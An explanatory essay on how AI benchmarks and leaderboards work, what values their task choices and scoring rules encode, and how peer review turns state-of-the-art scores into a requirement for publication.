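# How benchmarks shape AI research through peer review, competition and investment, and whether they can be made to reward safety

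## What is a benchmark, and what does it do for a research field?

A benchmark is a shared test that researchers use to compare artificial intelligence (AI) systems. It consists of a task, a dataset that represents the task, and a metric, a rule that turns a system's outputs into a number. Researchers use benchmarks to check whether a new method beats an old one, and companies quote benchmark scores when they release a product. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) add the condition that a community of researchers must adopt the dataset and metric as its common way of comparing methods.

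Suppose some pharmacists want software that can read the leaflets packed with medicines. The task is to answer questions about a leaflet, such as how many tablets an adult may take in a day. The pharmacists write 1,000 questions with correct answers, which form the dataset. They publish 100 of these, with the answers, as a training set that developers can use to build and adjust their systems, and withhold the other 900 as the test set. Their metric is accuracy, the share of test questions a system answers correctly. A program that always replies with the first number in the leaflet gets 270 right (30%), and an ordinary search program gets 540 (60%). These are the baselines, the existing methods that a new one has to beat. Then a team submits a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce text, and it gets 702 right (78%). The pharmacists rank the results on a web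 page called the leaderboard. The top score, 78%, is the state of the art (SOTA), meaning the best reported so far.

Real leaderboards have started just as modestly. *Datasets*, a chapter of Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan's textbook on fairness in machine learning, reproduces one from February 1999. The computer scientist Yann LeCun kept it on his personal website, and it listed results on MNIST, a collection of 70,000 images of handwritten digits. The simplest method on the list misread 12% of the test digits, and the best misread 0.7%.

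The pharmacists hold back 900 questions because a program could answer the published 100 from memory. They also need every system to answer the same 900. Around 1960, several American laboratories were working on machines that read handwriting, and only the inventors of each method had tested it. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) describes how two Bell Labs researchers, Highleyman and Kamentsky, collected 1,800 characters from 50 writers and tested the competing methods on them. One method, whose inventors had reported 78.4% accuracy, scored 19.6%.

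Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan report that when Recht and colleagues rebuilt the test sets of two image benchmarks using the original procedure, every model did worse, by an amount equal to about five years of progress. But the models that had done better on the old sets still did better on the new ones. So the 78% score on the leaflet test would probably change with new leaflets, while the order of the systems might not. In an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Moritz Hardt therefore calls rankings "the primary scientific export" of benchmarks, though he limits this claim to benchmarks with a single task. Most current tests of language models combine many tasks into one ranking, and adding a few weak models to such a ranking can change the order at the top.

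### Leaderboards that run on votes

Unlike the leaflet questions, a request for a wedding speech has no answer key. For requests like that, developers look to head-to-head leaderboards, where people vote on the answers. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the best known of these, a free website now called Arena. A visitor types any request, gets answers from two anonymous models side by side, and votes for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". The site reveals the models' names only after the vote.

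Arena's operators turn the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Each AI model $m$ has a strength $\xi_m$, and the probability that $m$ beats a rival $m'$ depends only on the difference between their strengths:

$$P(m \text{ beats } m') = \frac{1}{1+e^{\,\xi_{m'}-\xi_m}}$$

The operators then find the strengths that make the recorded votes most probable. If model A wins 75% of its votes against B, the formula puts A ahead by $\ln 3$, or about 1.1. If B also wins 75% against C, then A is about 2.2 ahead of C and should win 90% of the votes between them, even if the two have never been compared directly. This makes it easier to rank dozens of models when some pairs have few votes. However, it relies on the strong assumption that one number can describe each model's strength, so it cannot represent a circle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Arena originally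 used Elo, the chess system that adjusts a player's rating after each game. Chiang and colleagues explain that they switched because the Bradley–Terry strengths are better for statistical estimation.

The gaps between leading models can be tiny. *AI大模型周榜* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家 (IT Home), listed two Anthropic models at the top for the week to 6 September 2026: Claude Fable 5 with 1507 points (±5) and Claude Opus 4.6 with 1505 (±4). On a chess-style scale, a 400-point lead corresponds to odds of ten to one, so a two-point lead means the leader should win 50.3% of the votes that pick a winner. The top ten models were all within 15 points of each other, and a 15-point lead corresponds to a split of roughly 52 votes to 48.

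Votes are also more reliable for comparing models than for judging the quality of their answers. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) studied 1.26 million Arena votes on pairs of models that had not changed. In the fourteen pairs that people judged often in both 2023 and 2024, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. Across all the pairs, the stronger model's share of the decisive votes showed no trend in 2024. Voters had become harder to please without changing their minds about which model was better. A head-to-head leaderboard can therefore rank models fairly steadily, but a high rank is not evidence that a model's answers are good enough for a given use.

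### From proposal to renewal

Many datasets never become benchmarks, and those that do tend not to last. In *The Benchmark Lottery*, Dehghani, Tay and colleagues (2021) describe a life cycle that begins with a proposal. The proposal may be explicit, as with SQuAD, a 2016 set of reading-comprehension questions that became a shared task with its own leaderboard. It can also be a by-product of other work. The Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a dataset for judging whether text is positive or negative, first appeared in a paper about a new method.

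Researchers then either adopt the benchmark or ignore it, and its quality is only part of the reason. Early submissions and citations attract later ones. A benchmark can fail because its area already has too many, or because its metric is tedious to compute. It can also become popular late, when an influential paper happens to use it. During active use, many teams submit results, and setting a new state of the art brings publicity. The benchmark is mature when the community considers the task solved or can make no more meaningful progress on it. SQuAD reached this stage once systems matched human scores, after which most researchers moved on and a few kept working on the last hundredth of a percentage point. A benchmark is renewed when a harder or cleaner version is released, as happened with SQuAD in 2018.

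The stages are a rough outline based on well-known cases, and benchmarks can stay in use after models have nearly solved them. People were still using MNIST two decades after its release, although most researchers consider it too easy and the best models misread only a few illegible digits.

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the top systems' scores are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest level the benchmark seems to allow. If the top systems are tied at a low level, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a better method may separate them again. Matching human performance is not part of the definition, because two systems can both outscore people and still differ from each other.

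Akhtar and colleagues measure saturation by dividing the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the standard error of that gap to get $R$, then computing the index $e^{-R^2}$. It is near 1 when the top scores are close together and near 0 when they are far apart. Suppose the top five systems on the leaflet test score between 94% and 96%. Using all 900 questions would give a standard error of about one percentage point, an $R$ of 1.9 and an index of 0.02, which counts as low saturation. The method instead uses the square root of the number of questions, here 30, to stop very large datasets from dominating the results. This raises the standard error to 5.6 points and the index to 0.88, which counts as high saturation.

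That is a large change for one modelling choice. In a sensitivity check on 60 widely used benchmarks, the two versions ranked the benchmarks in much the same order (a correlation of 0.92), but put only 18% of them in the same category. The main result, that 29 of the 60 show saturation, is therefore less reliable than the ranking of benchmarks by saturation.

### Organic and formal evaluation

Most basic science is judged without leaderboards, through what Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, call organic evaluation. A few reviewers decide whether a paper deserves publication, and the field then decides what it is worth by building on it or ignoring it. Researchers weigh many qualities at once, such as novelty, robustness and cost. No central body runs this process, and it can take years. In formal evaluation, such as a clinical trial, a central body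 fixes the test and the procedure in advance, the test measures one quality or very few, and the result is immediate. Most sciences use some of each, but Koch and Peterson argue that formal evaluation has displaced organic evaluation to an unusual degree in AI research.

Drawing on archives, publication data and 45 interviews, the sociologists Koch and Peterson argue that organic evaluation had failed in AI by the mid-1980s. John McCarthy thought that intelligence was logical reasoning, while Marvin Minsky thought that it would emerge from many limited modules working together. Neither camp could produce a result that the other had to accept. Funders had no better way to judge progress. Koch and Peterson quote a history of one US government computing programme, according to which managers learned about progress from "atmosphere, body language, perspiration, and nervousness".

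A shared score changed this, partly by letting researchers find out the same afternoon whether a new idea helped. Kenneth Church, a language researcher whom Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan quote, recalls that researchers who had at first objected to being tested twice a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

A shared score can also settle what counts as progress. In 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental company, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own software. One technique that did well was matrix factorisation, which describes each customer and each film with a short list of numbers and predicts a rating by combining the two lists. Researchers had proposed it for film recommendations as early as 1998, but nobody had shown that it beat the usual methods until it did so on the Netflix leaderboard.

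The contest was open enough that the contestant usually credited with it could compete under a pseudonym, Simon Funk. A newcomer needed only a better score, not a university post or knowledge of film. Kaggle, a company that runs such contests, had more than 5 million registered users when Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan wrote, and over 130,000 of them had competed. Outsiders such as funders and executives can also read a leaderboard.

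But a field can agree on a target that turns out not to matter much. The team that won the Netflix prize in 2009 had combined 104 algorithms, and Orr and Kang write that Netflix never deployed the result. The gain in accuracy did not justify the engineering work, and the company was by then moving to streaming, where it could observe what customers did instead of asking them for ratings.

Speed, agreement and openness all depend on people using the same test, so a benchmark works partly by coordinating researchers. A researcher who thinks the leaflet questions are badly chosen still has reason to report a score on them, because rival methods have been scored only on those questions. This also makes an accepted benchmark hard to replace. Orr and Kang note that a more demanding dataset often ends up supplementing the old one.

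### Dates, and a claim to test

Highleyman set out many of the principles of benchmarking in a 1959 doctoral thesis, and in 1963 he offered to mail the Bell Labs characters to anyone who paid for copying and shipping. The practice faded in the 1970s and returned in the mid-1980s, when DARPA, the US defence research agency, began to judge speech recognition by scored contests. In 1987 David Aha, a doctoral student at the University of California, Irvine, put a collection of datasets online for anyone to use. Shared tests were introduced for text search in 1992 and face recognition in 1993, and MNIST followed in 1998. The Netflix contest ran from 2006 to 2009. The ImageNet image-recognition contest ran from 2010 to 2017, and its turning point was a neural network's win in 2012. Arena opened in 2023. In 2024 John Jumper and Demis Hassabis shared a Nobel Prize for predicting protein structures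 with a method that had far outscored earlier ones on a benchmark called CASP. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) counts this as the first Nobel for benchmark-driven research.

Dehghani and colleagues claim in their introduction that a research community collectively decides over time which shared tasks and values matter, through the norms of peer review and the investment of resources. They assert this more than they demonstrate it, but it can be checked. If they are right, we would expect reviewers to ask for scores on accepted benchmarks and mark down papers without them. We would also expect researchers to change what they work on when the accepted benchmark changes, and money and computing power to go to work that scores well.

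The influence may also run the other way, with companies deciding what to build and then picking the benchmarks that show it off. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) takes roughly this view of the benchmarks that developers highlight, calling them "flexible narrative devices" that serve market positioning more than measurement. Developers have plenty to choose from. Akhtar and colleagues found 190 different benchmarks in 61 reports that major AI companies published between January 2022 and November 2025. To tell the two explanations apart, we need cases in which the benchmark came first and the work changed afterwards.

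## What values does a benchmark carry?

The people who build a benchmark choose the tasks, collect the data, pick a metric and decide how to combine the scores, and each choice helps some systems and hurts others. Dehghani and colleagues write that benchmarks therefore "encode values about what is salient and important". "Value" is used here in a broad sense that Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2022), in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, take from the philosophy of science, where a value is a property that people consider desirable in a certain kind of thing, as speed is in an antelope.

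Suppose the pharmacists add two tasks to their leaflet test. Besides answering questions about doses, a model must now list side effects and name the other medicines that a patient must not take at the same time. Model A scores 92, 90 and 40 on the three tasks, and model B scores 78, 76 and 74.

| How the pharmacists combine the scores | Model A | Model B | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all three tasks | 74 | 76 | B |
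| Average without the third task | 91 | 77 | A |
| Lowest score | 40 | 74 | B |
| Middle score (median) | 90 | 76 | A |
| Number of tasks won | 2 | 1 | A |

The two models are the same in every row. If the third task has weight $w$ and the other two share the rest equally, A's total is $91 - 51w$ and B's is $77 - 3w$. The totals are equal when $w = 14/48$, or about 29%. Equal weighting gives the third task 33%, so B wins, but A would win if the pharmacists cared slightly less about dangerous combinations. How much they should care depends on what happens to a patient who misses a warning, which the scores don't measure.

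### Choosing the tasks

The best-documented case is GLUE (General Language Understanding Evaluation), a suite of English tests that became the usual proving ground for early large language models such as Google's BERT. Wang, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *GLUE*, list nine tasks. Two of them involve a single sentence, such as deciding whether a film review is positive. The other seven give the system a pair of texts and ask how they are related. For example, does "a dog is asleep on the sofa" imply "an animal is indoors"? (Dehghani and colleagues count eight tasks, seven of them of this matching kind.)

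A system can convert each sentence in such a pair separately into a list of numbers and then compare the lists, or it can take in both sentences together and relate each word of one to each word of the other. Transformers, the neural networks behind most current language models, can do the second through a mechanism called attention, which gives them an advantage on seven of the tasks. Dehghani and colleagues therefore argue that a high GLUE score mixes up how well a model represents text with how well its design suits pairs of sentences.

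The advantage may also disappear in practice. A search engine can convert a million documents into numbers once and reuse the results, whereas a model that reads the query and the document together would need a million runs for every search. Dehghani and colleagues suggest that equally practical tasks might have encouraged other designs, such as convolutional networks, which work on short stretches of neighbouring words, though this is conjecture because nobody adopted such a benchmark.

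The tilt was partly deliberate, and the GLUE paper states some of the benchmark's values openly. Wang and colleagues explain that an earlier suite tested only systems that process each sentence separately, and that they wanted GLUE to help methods that relate one sentence to another. They also included tasks with very little training data (634 examples in the smallest, against 393,000 in the largest) to favour models that apply what they learn on one task to another.

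Other choices were more practical. By July 2019 the best system had passed the human score on GLUE, and many of the same researchers released a harder suite of eight tasks. Wang, Pruksachatkun and colleagues write in *SuperGLUE* that they asked the research community for proposals and received about 30. They wanted English texts, existing public training data, a suitable licence, a simple format and a metric that a computer could calculate. The tasks had to be too hard for current systems but within reach of most college-educated English speakers. They ruled out anything that needed specialist knowledge, such as medical notes, and rejected some text-writing tasks because no automatic metric matched human judgement well enough.

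Each of these rules is sensible, but together they favour short English texts on everyday subjects with answers that are easy to mark. The rule against specialist knowledge might well have excluded the leaflet test. Raji and colleagues call such collections "samples of convenience", because no theory of language understanding justifies choosing these particular tasks.

Dehghani and colleagues tested how much the selection of tasks matters. They ranked about 55 models by their scores on different subsets of SuperGLUE's eight tasks. The 70 possible subsets of four tasks produced six different winners. In the top three or top five places, almost 60 of the 70 rankings differed from one another.

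This result is weaker than it first appears. Many of the models were variants of the Transformer with one component altered, so we would expect their scores to be close. Some of the tasks are also small. SuperGLUE's pronoun task has 146 test questions, so each is worth 0.7 percentage points. Chance could therefore explain some of the changes in which model came first. And with only six winners among the 55 models, about 49 never came first, whichever four tasks were chosen.

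The same paper's second case, which is harder to dismiss, covers 32 image models that differ in design, size and training data, scored on 19 tasks that range from naming flowers to finding cancer in tissue scans. The ranking on a single task had an average Kendall correlation of about 0.60 with the overall ranking, which means the two rankings put roughly 80% of pairs of models in the same order. On some tasks the correlation was negative.

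### Whose data, and whose mistakes

A task can sound universal while its data come from a few places. ImageNet's creators said they were trying to map "the entire world of objects", and they searched for pictures in several languages. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of the 2011 version in which 45% of the images came from the United States, about 1% from China and 1.2% from India. Another study they cite found that searching in Hindi would have produced very different pictures of weddings, and even of spices. A model can do well on ImageNet's wedding pictures but fail to recognize most of the world's weddings. GLUE and SuperGLUE have "language" in their full names but test only English.

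The metric then determines how much each mistake counts. Accuracy gives every question the same weight, and Birhane and colleagues point out that this is a choice that can work against people who are rare in the data. Suppose 800 of the 900 leaflet questions are in English and 100 are in Polish. A system that gets 95% of the English questions and 50% of the Polish ones right has an overall accuracy of 90%. Averaging the scores for the two languages would give 72.5%. Polish patients would get a wrong answer half the time in either case, but only the lower score would be likely to prompt anyone to investigate.

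Equal weights also count a wrong storage temperature as heavily as a wrong dose. Kiri Wagstaff, a machine learning researcher whom Raji and colleagues quote, made a similar point about classic datasets of irises and mushrooms. An accuracy of 80% may be enough for sorting irises, but someone who plans to eat the mushrooms needs 99% or more. The average of the two scores is hard to interpret because a percentage point means something different in each.

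### Combining the scores

Wang and colleagues write that they weighted SuperGLUE's tasks equally because they lacked "a fair criterion" for choosing the weights. Most suites also weight their tasks equally. In *Vote'n'Rank*, Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues (2022) call this an "unspoken utilitarian" principle, because it resembles the moral view that we should maximise the sum of everyone's welfare. An egalitarian would instead look at whoever is worst off, which corresponds to ranking models A and B by their lowest scores. The two views differ on whether a model can make up for a poor result on one task with good results on others.

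Averaging scores also means treating points on different tasks as comparable. On a suite of 46 Atari video games, programs outscore people by orders of magnitude on a few games, and those few dominate the mean. Dehghani and colleagues report that researchers increasingly use the median instead, which ranks the programs differently. The median has its own bias, since a program can do terribly on its worst games without lowering its median score.

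Rofin and colleagues borrowed alternatives to averaging from social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. They treated each task as a voter that ranks the systems. One of their rules counts only first places. The Borda rule gives a system one point for every rival below it on each task. When they re-ranked the 30 entries on GLUE, the human baseline rose by up to 13 places. Humans came second under the first-place rule because they were best at several tasks, even though their average was lower. All the rules produced the same winner on GLUE, but on SuperGLUE three of the seven alternatives produced a different winner from the average. Some of the differences lower in the rankings come from ties. Most systems never come first on any task, so the first-place rule leaves 25 of the 30 GLUE entries tied with another.

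Voting brings problems that averaging avoids. Gordienko, Jansen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Arrow*, looked at language models on 57 subjects of exam questions, with accuracy, response time and answer length as the voters. These are the rankings of three models on formal logic:

| Metric | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 |
| Speed | Qwen1.5 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
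| Shortness of answer | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Qwen1.5 |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on two of three metrics, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on two, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on two. Comparing the models by majority of metrics therefore gives a cycle with no top model. Gordienko and colleagues searched through sets of three metrics and found at least one such cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects.

Ranking by average position removes the circles, but adding a model can then change the order of the others. On high school world history, Claude 3 Opus was third among 15 models. When the researchers added Llama 2, which was less accurate than all of them, Claude 3 Opus fell to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5. Llama 2 was faster than Claude 3 Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so it pushed Claude 3 Opus down a place on speed but not GPT-3.5. The researchers found such changes in 44 subjects.

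The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1950 that no voting rule can escape all such trouble. Suppose there are at least three models and at least two metrics, and we want a rule that turns any possible set of rankings into one consistent overall ranking. Arrow's theorem shows that the rule cannot meet all three of these conditions:

- If every metric puts A above B, the overall ranking does too.
- The order of A and B depends only on how the metrics order those two, and not on any third model.
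- No single metric always decides the outcome.

The theorem doesn't apply to averages of raw scores, because averaging uses the size of the differences as well as the order. But averaging assumes that a point on one task is worth a point on another, which SuperGLUE's designers could not justify.

Gordienko and colleagues are more optimistic than this may suggest. The theorem applies to rules that must work for every possible set of rankings, but the rankings that real metrics produce follow patterns. If the models can be put in an order, perhaps from small to large, so that each metric ranks one point in that order highest and ranks models lower the further they are from it on either side, majority voting gives a consistent ranking. Gordienko and colleagues tested 3,486 combinations of models and metrics, and in 1,426 of them (41%) this condition held in all 57 subjects. Benchmark designers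 can therefore check whether their metrics allow a coherent ranking before they publish one, though the ranking will still depend on which metrics they include.

### What the score leaves out

Many leaderboards rank models by their predictions alone. *Utility is in the Eye of the User* (Ethayarajh and Jurafsky, 2020) treats both leaderboards and the people who use language software as consumers, and compares their utility, the economic term for the benefit a consumer gets from a product. Users benefit from a model's accuracy, but large size, high energy use and slow responses reduce its utility to them. A typical leaderboard leaves these out, so its top model can be worthless to somebody who can't afford to run it.

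Any gain in accuracy is of some use to a user, but on a leaderboard a gain matters only if it moves the model up a place. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky imagine a task on which two simple models score 78% and 81% and a large one scores 92%. Many users might want a small model with about 85%, but they argue that the leaderboard gives nobody a reason to build it. Such a model would actually take second place, so the argument is stronger for a crowded leaderboard, such as one they cite where most entries are large models that score above 85%.

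They concede that people build cheaper models anyway. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, is 40% smaller and 60% faster and keeps 97% of its language ability. Lower running costs are already an incentive, so they claim only that leaderboards add no further one. They propose requiring entrants to report size, speed and energy use, and letting each user re-rank the models by their own priorities. Some evaluations now record part of this information. For example, the exam data that Gordienko and colleagues used include response times.

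Machine learning papers used to routinely show how much training data a method needed. Koch and Peterson describe the learning curve, a graph of a method's accuracy against the number of training examples. Suppose one method reads leaflets with 75% accuracy after 200 labelled examples and 80% after 20,000, while another goes from 55% to 90%. A hospital with 200 labelled leaflets should choose the first method. But a table that shows only accuracy after 20,000 examples puts the second method ahead by ten points, and the hospital can't see that the first is better with 200.

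According to Koch and Peterson, the expectation that papers would include these graphs encouraged researchers to develop methods that learn from little data. Tables of accuracy have since largely replaced the graphs, removing that encouragement. GLUE restored some of it by including tasks with few labelled examples, but teams could still train their models beforehand on vast amounts of ordinary text. The SuperGLUE paper credits the rapid gains on GLUE partly to growth in models, computing power and data.

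A benchmark can also measure a property but leave it out of the ranking. SuperGLUE includes a check for gender bias, with pairs of sentences that are identical except for a male or female pronoun. A fair system should give the same answer to both. The result appears separately and does not affect a system's overall score. The designers had reason to be careful with this measure, because a system that always gives the same answer would get 100%. BERT gave matching answers to 97.8% of the pairs, but its accuracy was 51.7%, close to random guessing. Still, a team could not climb the leaderboard by reducing gender bias.

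### Can a finite test stand for general ability?

GLUE and SuperGLUE are named as measures of general language understanding. Raji and colleagues argue that no dataset can measure this, and illustrate the point with a 1974 *Sesame Street* book. Grover, a puppet monster, visits a museum that claims to contain everything in the whole wide world. He walks through the Carrot Room and the Tall Hall, then reaches a door marked "Everything Else", which leads outside.

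Raji and colleagues argue, roughly, that any dataset is finite and was collected at a certain time, in a certain language and for a certain purpose. General ability means coping with situations that nobody listed in advance, including ones that call for knowledge of the world, which has no fixed limits. A high score therefore shows that a system can do the tasks in the dataset, and any broader claim needs further evidence. Adding tasks does not solve the problem, just as a few more rooms would not complete Grover's museum. When Microsoft announced in January 2021 that its DeBERTa model had beaten the human score on SuperGLUE, it called this "an important milestone toward general AI". Raji and colleagues cite the announcement as an example of a claim that a benchmark cannot support.

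Every test is finite, so it can only sample the ability it measures. A driving test lasts less than an hour, but the examiner knows that it samples ordinary driving on public roads and can check whether people who pass have fewer accidents. In the early speech recognition contests, anyone could compare the test recordings with the job the software had to do. Nobody has listed everything that language understanding involves, so we can't say whether GLUE's tasks are a fair sample of it. This is a problem of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its name describes.

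Gordienko and colleagues cite recent findings that models' scores on many benchmarks often follow one or a few underlying dimensions. If so, a modest set of tests could predict how a model will do on many others. This makes it hard to defend the strongest reading of the museum argument, that nothing general can be learned from a finite test. But the predictions are about other benchmarks, which also consist largely of short questions with answers that are easy to mark.

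Raji and colleagues would keep benchmarks, but only for well-defined practical tasks. For broader questions, they would use other methods, such as analysing a system's errors or removing one component at a time to see what it contributes.

### What influential papers value

If benchmarks pass their values on to researchers, those values should appear in the researchers' papers. Birhane and colleagues looked for them in 100 highly cited papers from two leading machine learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, half from 2008 and 2009 and half from 2018 and 2019. They read the abstracts, introductions, discussions and conclusions line by line and recorded every property the text presented as a merit. They found 59 values in more than 3,500 sentences.

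Performance appeared as a value in 96% of the papers, usually as a better score than earlier methods on some dataset. The next most common values were generalisation (89%), building on past work (88%), quantitative evidence (85%), efficiency (84%) and novelty (77%). No paper mentioned justice or autonomy. Of the papers, 68% did not mention any need of society, and 98% did not mention that the work could do harm, even though some of them dealt with identifying people in images or swapping faces in video. Many papers used words like "progress" and "improvement" to mean higher accuracy.

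Only 15% of the papers that praised efficiency valued needing few resources. More often, they valued being able to train a larger model or use more data with the same resources. The figure for efficiency therefore contradicts Ethayarajh and Jurafsky less than it first seems to.

Coding of this kind involves judgement, and two people who independently coded 40% of the papers agreed moderately on which values each paper contained (0.45 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They agreed much more on how common each value was relative to the others, so the ranking is more reliable than the label on any one sentence. Birhane and colleagues also conclude that the leading values favour organisations that are already powerful, because large datasets and models suit those who can pay for them. That is an interpretation of the sentences, and the counts alone do not establish it.

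The counts also don't show that benchmarks caused any of this, since researchers who already cared about accuracy may have built benchmarks that measure it. The sample also stops in 2019, before chatbots made AI a mass product. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) extends the approach to abstracts from many parts of computer science over time, but leaves to future work whether a paper's values are linked to its citations or funding.

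### Visible and hidden values

Defenders of benchmarks can accept nearly all of this and reply that reviewers and funders who judge work without a score also have preferences, which outsiders can't inspect. Before DARPA introduced scored contests, connections helped researchers get its money. Koch and Peterson quote the AI pioneer Edward Feigenbaum, who recalled an "in" group of a few leading researchers and their students.

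The first speech recognition contest, in 1987, used a crude metric that counted correctly recognised words and ignored how much each word mattered to the meaning. A statistical method that linguists had dismissed as "dumb engineering" narrowly beat a system built on hand-written rules, and won clearly the following year. Although the metric was crude, a committee of experts might have taken a long time to reach the same verdict.

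A public metric is also easier to criticise than a committee. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky note that a leaderboard's preferences, unlike any human judge's, are completely visible in its ranking. Dehghani and colleagues could recalculate SuperGLUE, and Rofin and colleagues could re-rank GLUE, because the scores for each task were available. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) describes the field's values openly for a related reason, in the hope that researchers who become aware of them will be able to change some.

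This is a good defence of publishing the scores for every task, but a weaker one of the single overall score. Someone who sees only that B beats A by 76 to 74 cannot tell that A failed on dangerous combinations of medicines. Criticism also has to reach people who can change the test. When the GLUE team designed SuperGLUE, they acknowledged that GLUE had been limited to single sentences and pairs, and they added tasks with longer texts. They kept the equal weights, although they said they had no fair criterion for weighting the tasks.

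## How did benchmark results become a test for publication?

A benchmark's values affect researchers only if they have a reason to use the benchmark, and for many of them that reason is peer review. AI researchers publish mainly at conferences. A few anonymous colleagues read each submitted paper and score it, and an area chair, a researcher who oversees the reviewing of several papers, weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. Kim, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review*, note that computer scientists often rate these conferences as highly as journals, or higher. Rogers and Augenstein (2020), in *What Can We Do to Improve Peer Review in NLP?*, add that almost every hiring and grant committee expects to see papers from conferences that reject most submissions. (NLP is natural language processing, the part of AI that deals with human language.)

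Peer review can turn a benchmark into an entry requirement in four steps:

1. Reviewers have many papers and little time, so they look for a quick test of quality.
2. A score below the state of the art, or no score at all on a familiar benchmark, gives them a reason to reject a paper.
3. Authors expect this and run the familiar benchmarks before they submit.
4. Every new paper with a score on the benchmark gives later reviewers another number to ask for, which makes the benchmark harder to replace.

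There is good evidence that reviewers are overloaded and take shortcuts, but much less about how much a benchmark score affects a paper's chances of acceptance.

### Why reviewers want a quick test

The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) received 6,538 submissions in 2023 and 24,661 in 2026. It had 17,886 reviewers in 2026, so even with only three reviews per paper, each would have had about four papers to review. Rogers and Augenstein estimate that reviewers have a few hours for each review, which is too short to rerun the experiments. Reviewers also miss errors visible in the text. Kim and colleagues cite a test at a machine learning conference in which the organisers planted a flaw in a paper, and only one of 79 human reviews caught it.

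Rogers and Augenstein argue that the reviewers' task is badly defined. Conferences ask them to pick out roughly the best quarter of the submissions, but many papers are about equally good and have different strengths. At a computer networking conference in 2006, the organisers settled the easy cases first and then assigned up to nine more reviewers to each disputed paper. These reviewers had to decide, for example, whether an incomplete evaluation was worse than a narrow range of uses, and they were reportedly "nearly driven insane" by the comparisons.

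People who face a question like this often answer an easier one without noticing, as the psychologist Daniel Kahneman has described. "Does this paper beat the state of the art?" is an easy question. Another that Rogers and Augenstein suspect reviewers of asking is whether there is any obvious way to improve the paper. They think this may explain why short papers do worse than long ones. In 2020, EMNLP, a leading NLP conference, accepted 24.6% of long papers and 16.7% of short ones, and a short paper has less room for the experiments that a reviewer might miss. (Short papers might also just be weaker on average.)

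Suppose a student writes a program that answers the pharmacists' leaflet questions on a cheap phone with no internet connection. It gets 74% right, and the state of the art is 78%. To judge whether working offline on a cheap phone is worth losing four points, a reviewer would have to know something about who reads the leaflets, what phones they own and which mistakes the program makes. Comparing 74 with 78 takes a few seconds, and "does not outperform the state of the art" sounds like an objective reason to reject the paper. A second reviewer asks why the paper reports no results on two other medical benchmarks.

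The student now has good reason to run all three benchmarks before submitting again, and perhaps to swap the small model for a larger one that scores better. Other students look at which benchmarks the accepted papers used and run the same ones. This can happen even if nobody involved believes the leaflet questions are a good test, as long as they expect the next reviewer to ask for the score.

The published record fits this account. Dehghani and colleagues checked the highly cited papers on improving pretrained language models and found that all of them reported results on GLUE, a suite made up mostly of sentence-pair tasks. This doesn't establish that reviewers were the reason, because the sample leaves out papers that reviewers rejected or that nobody read. Some authors may have used GLUE because they found it informative, and some papers may be highly cited because of a high GLUE score.

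The shortcut most disadvantages work that has no leaderboard. A reviewer of a completely new idea has no earlier scores to consult, and Rogers and Augenstein think this pushes reviewers towards safe papers with clear predecessors. They also complain that requiring comparison with the latest system puts authors on a "hamster wheel", because a newer system may come out before they can submit.

They argue from experience and other people's studies, and did not measure how often reviewers apply the test. Their paper describes NLP in 2020, when BERT and related models dominated the field.

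### The rules against it

Conference organisers know about the problem. EMNLP published a list of bad reasons to reject a paper in 2020, and ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for the main NLP conferences, has since built a similar list into its guidelines. Three of its items bear directly on benchmarks:

| Item | The reviewer's objection | The guidance |
|---|---|---|
| H5 | The results do not beat the state of the art | This is a flaw only if the authors claimed to beat it. A paper may instead improve efficiency, interpretability or fairness, for example. |
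| H13 | The authors could also do another experiment | A paper needs enough evidence for its own claims. Further experiments are suggestions and not reasons to reject. |
| H14 | The authors should compare their system with a closed model | The request is reasonable only if it bears directly on a claim in the paper. |

According to H5, state-of-the-art results are "neither necessary nor sufficient for a scientific contribution". H14 concerns models such as those behind ChatGPT, whose developers disclose little about how they work. The test questions may have been in such a model's training data, so a comparison with it may mean little. The guidelines also reject the assumption that researchers can ask scientific questions only about the best models.

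Reviewers can still ask for a comparison. The guidelines tell them to name any baselines they think are missing, and to check whether the authors tuned their baselines well enough for a fair comparison. Whether a comparison is relevant depends on what the paper claims. A system that scores 78% in a data centre is the obvious comparison if the student claims to have built a better leaflet reader, but it is irrelevant if the student claims to have built one that works offline on a cheap phone.

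Since October 2024, authors have been able to report reviewers who break these rules. The area chair decides whether the complaint has merit. Since May 2025, ACL Rolling Review has also been able to bar "highly irresponsible" reviewers from submitting their own work in the next round. The offences it lists are extremely short reviews, an unprofessional tone and text generated by a language model. A polite, full-length review that rejects a paper for not beating the best benchmark result would probably not count as an offence.

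The scoring form also leaves room to mark a paper down for its benchmark result. Since February 2025, reviewers have scored soundness and excitement separately and given an overall recommendation. They must justify a low score for soundness but not for excitement, which reflects personal taste. Separating the two is honest, but it still lets a reviewer who is unimpressed by 74% give a low excitement score without saying why.

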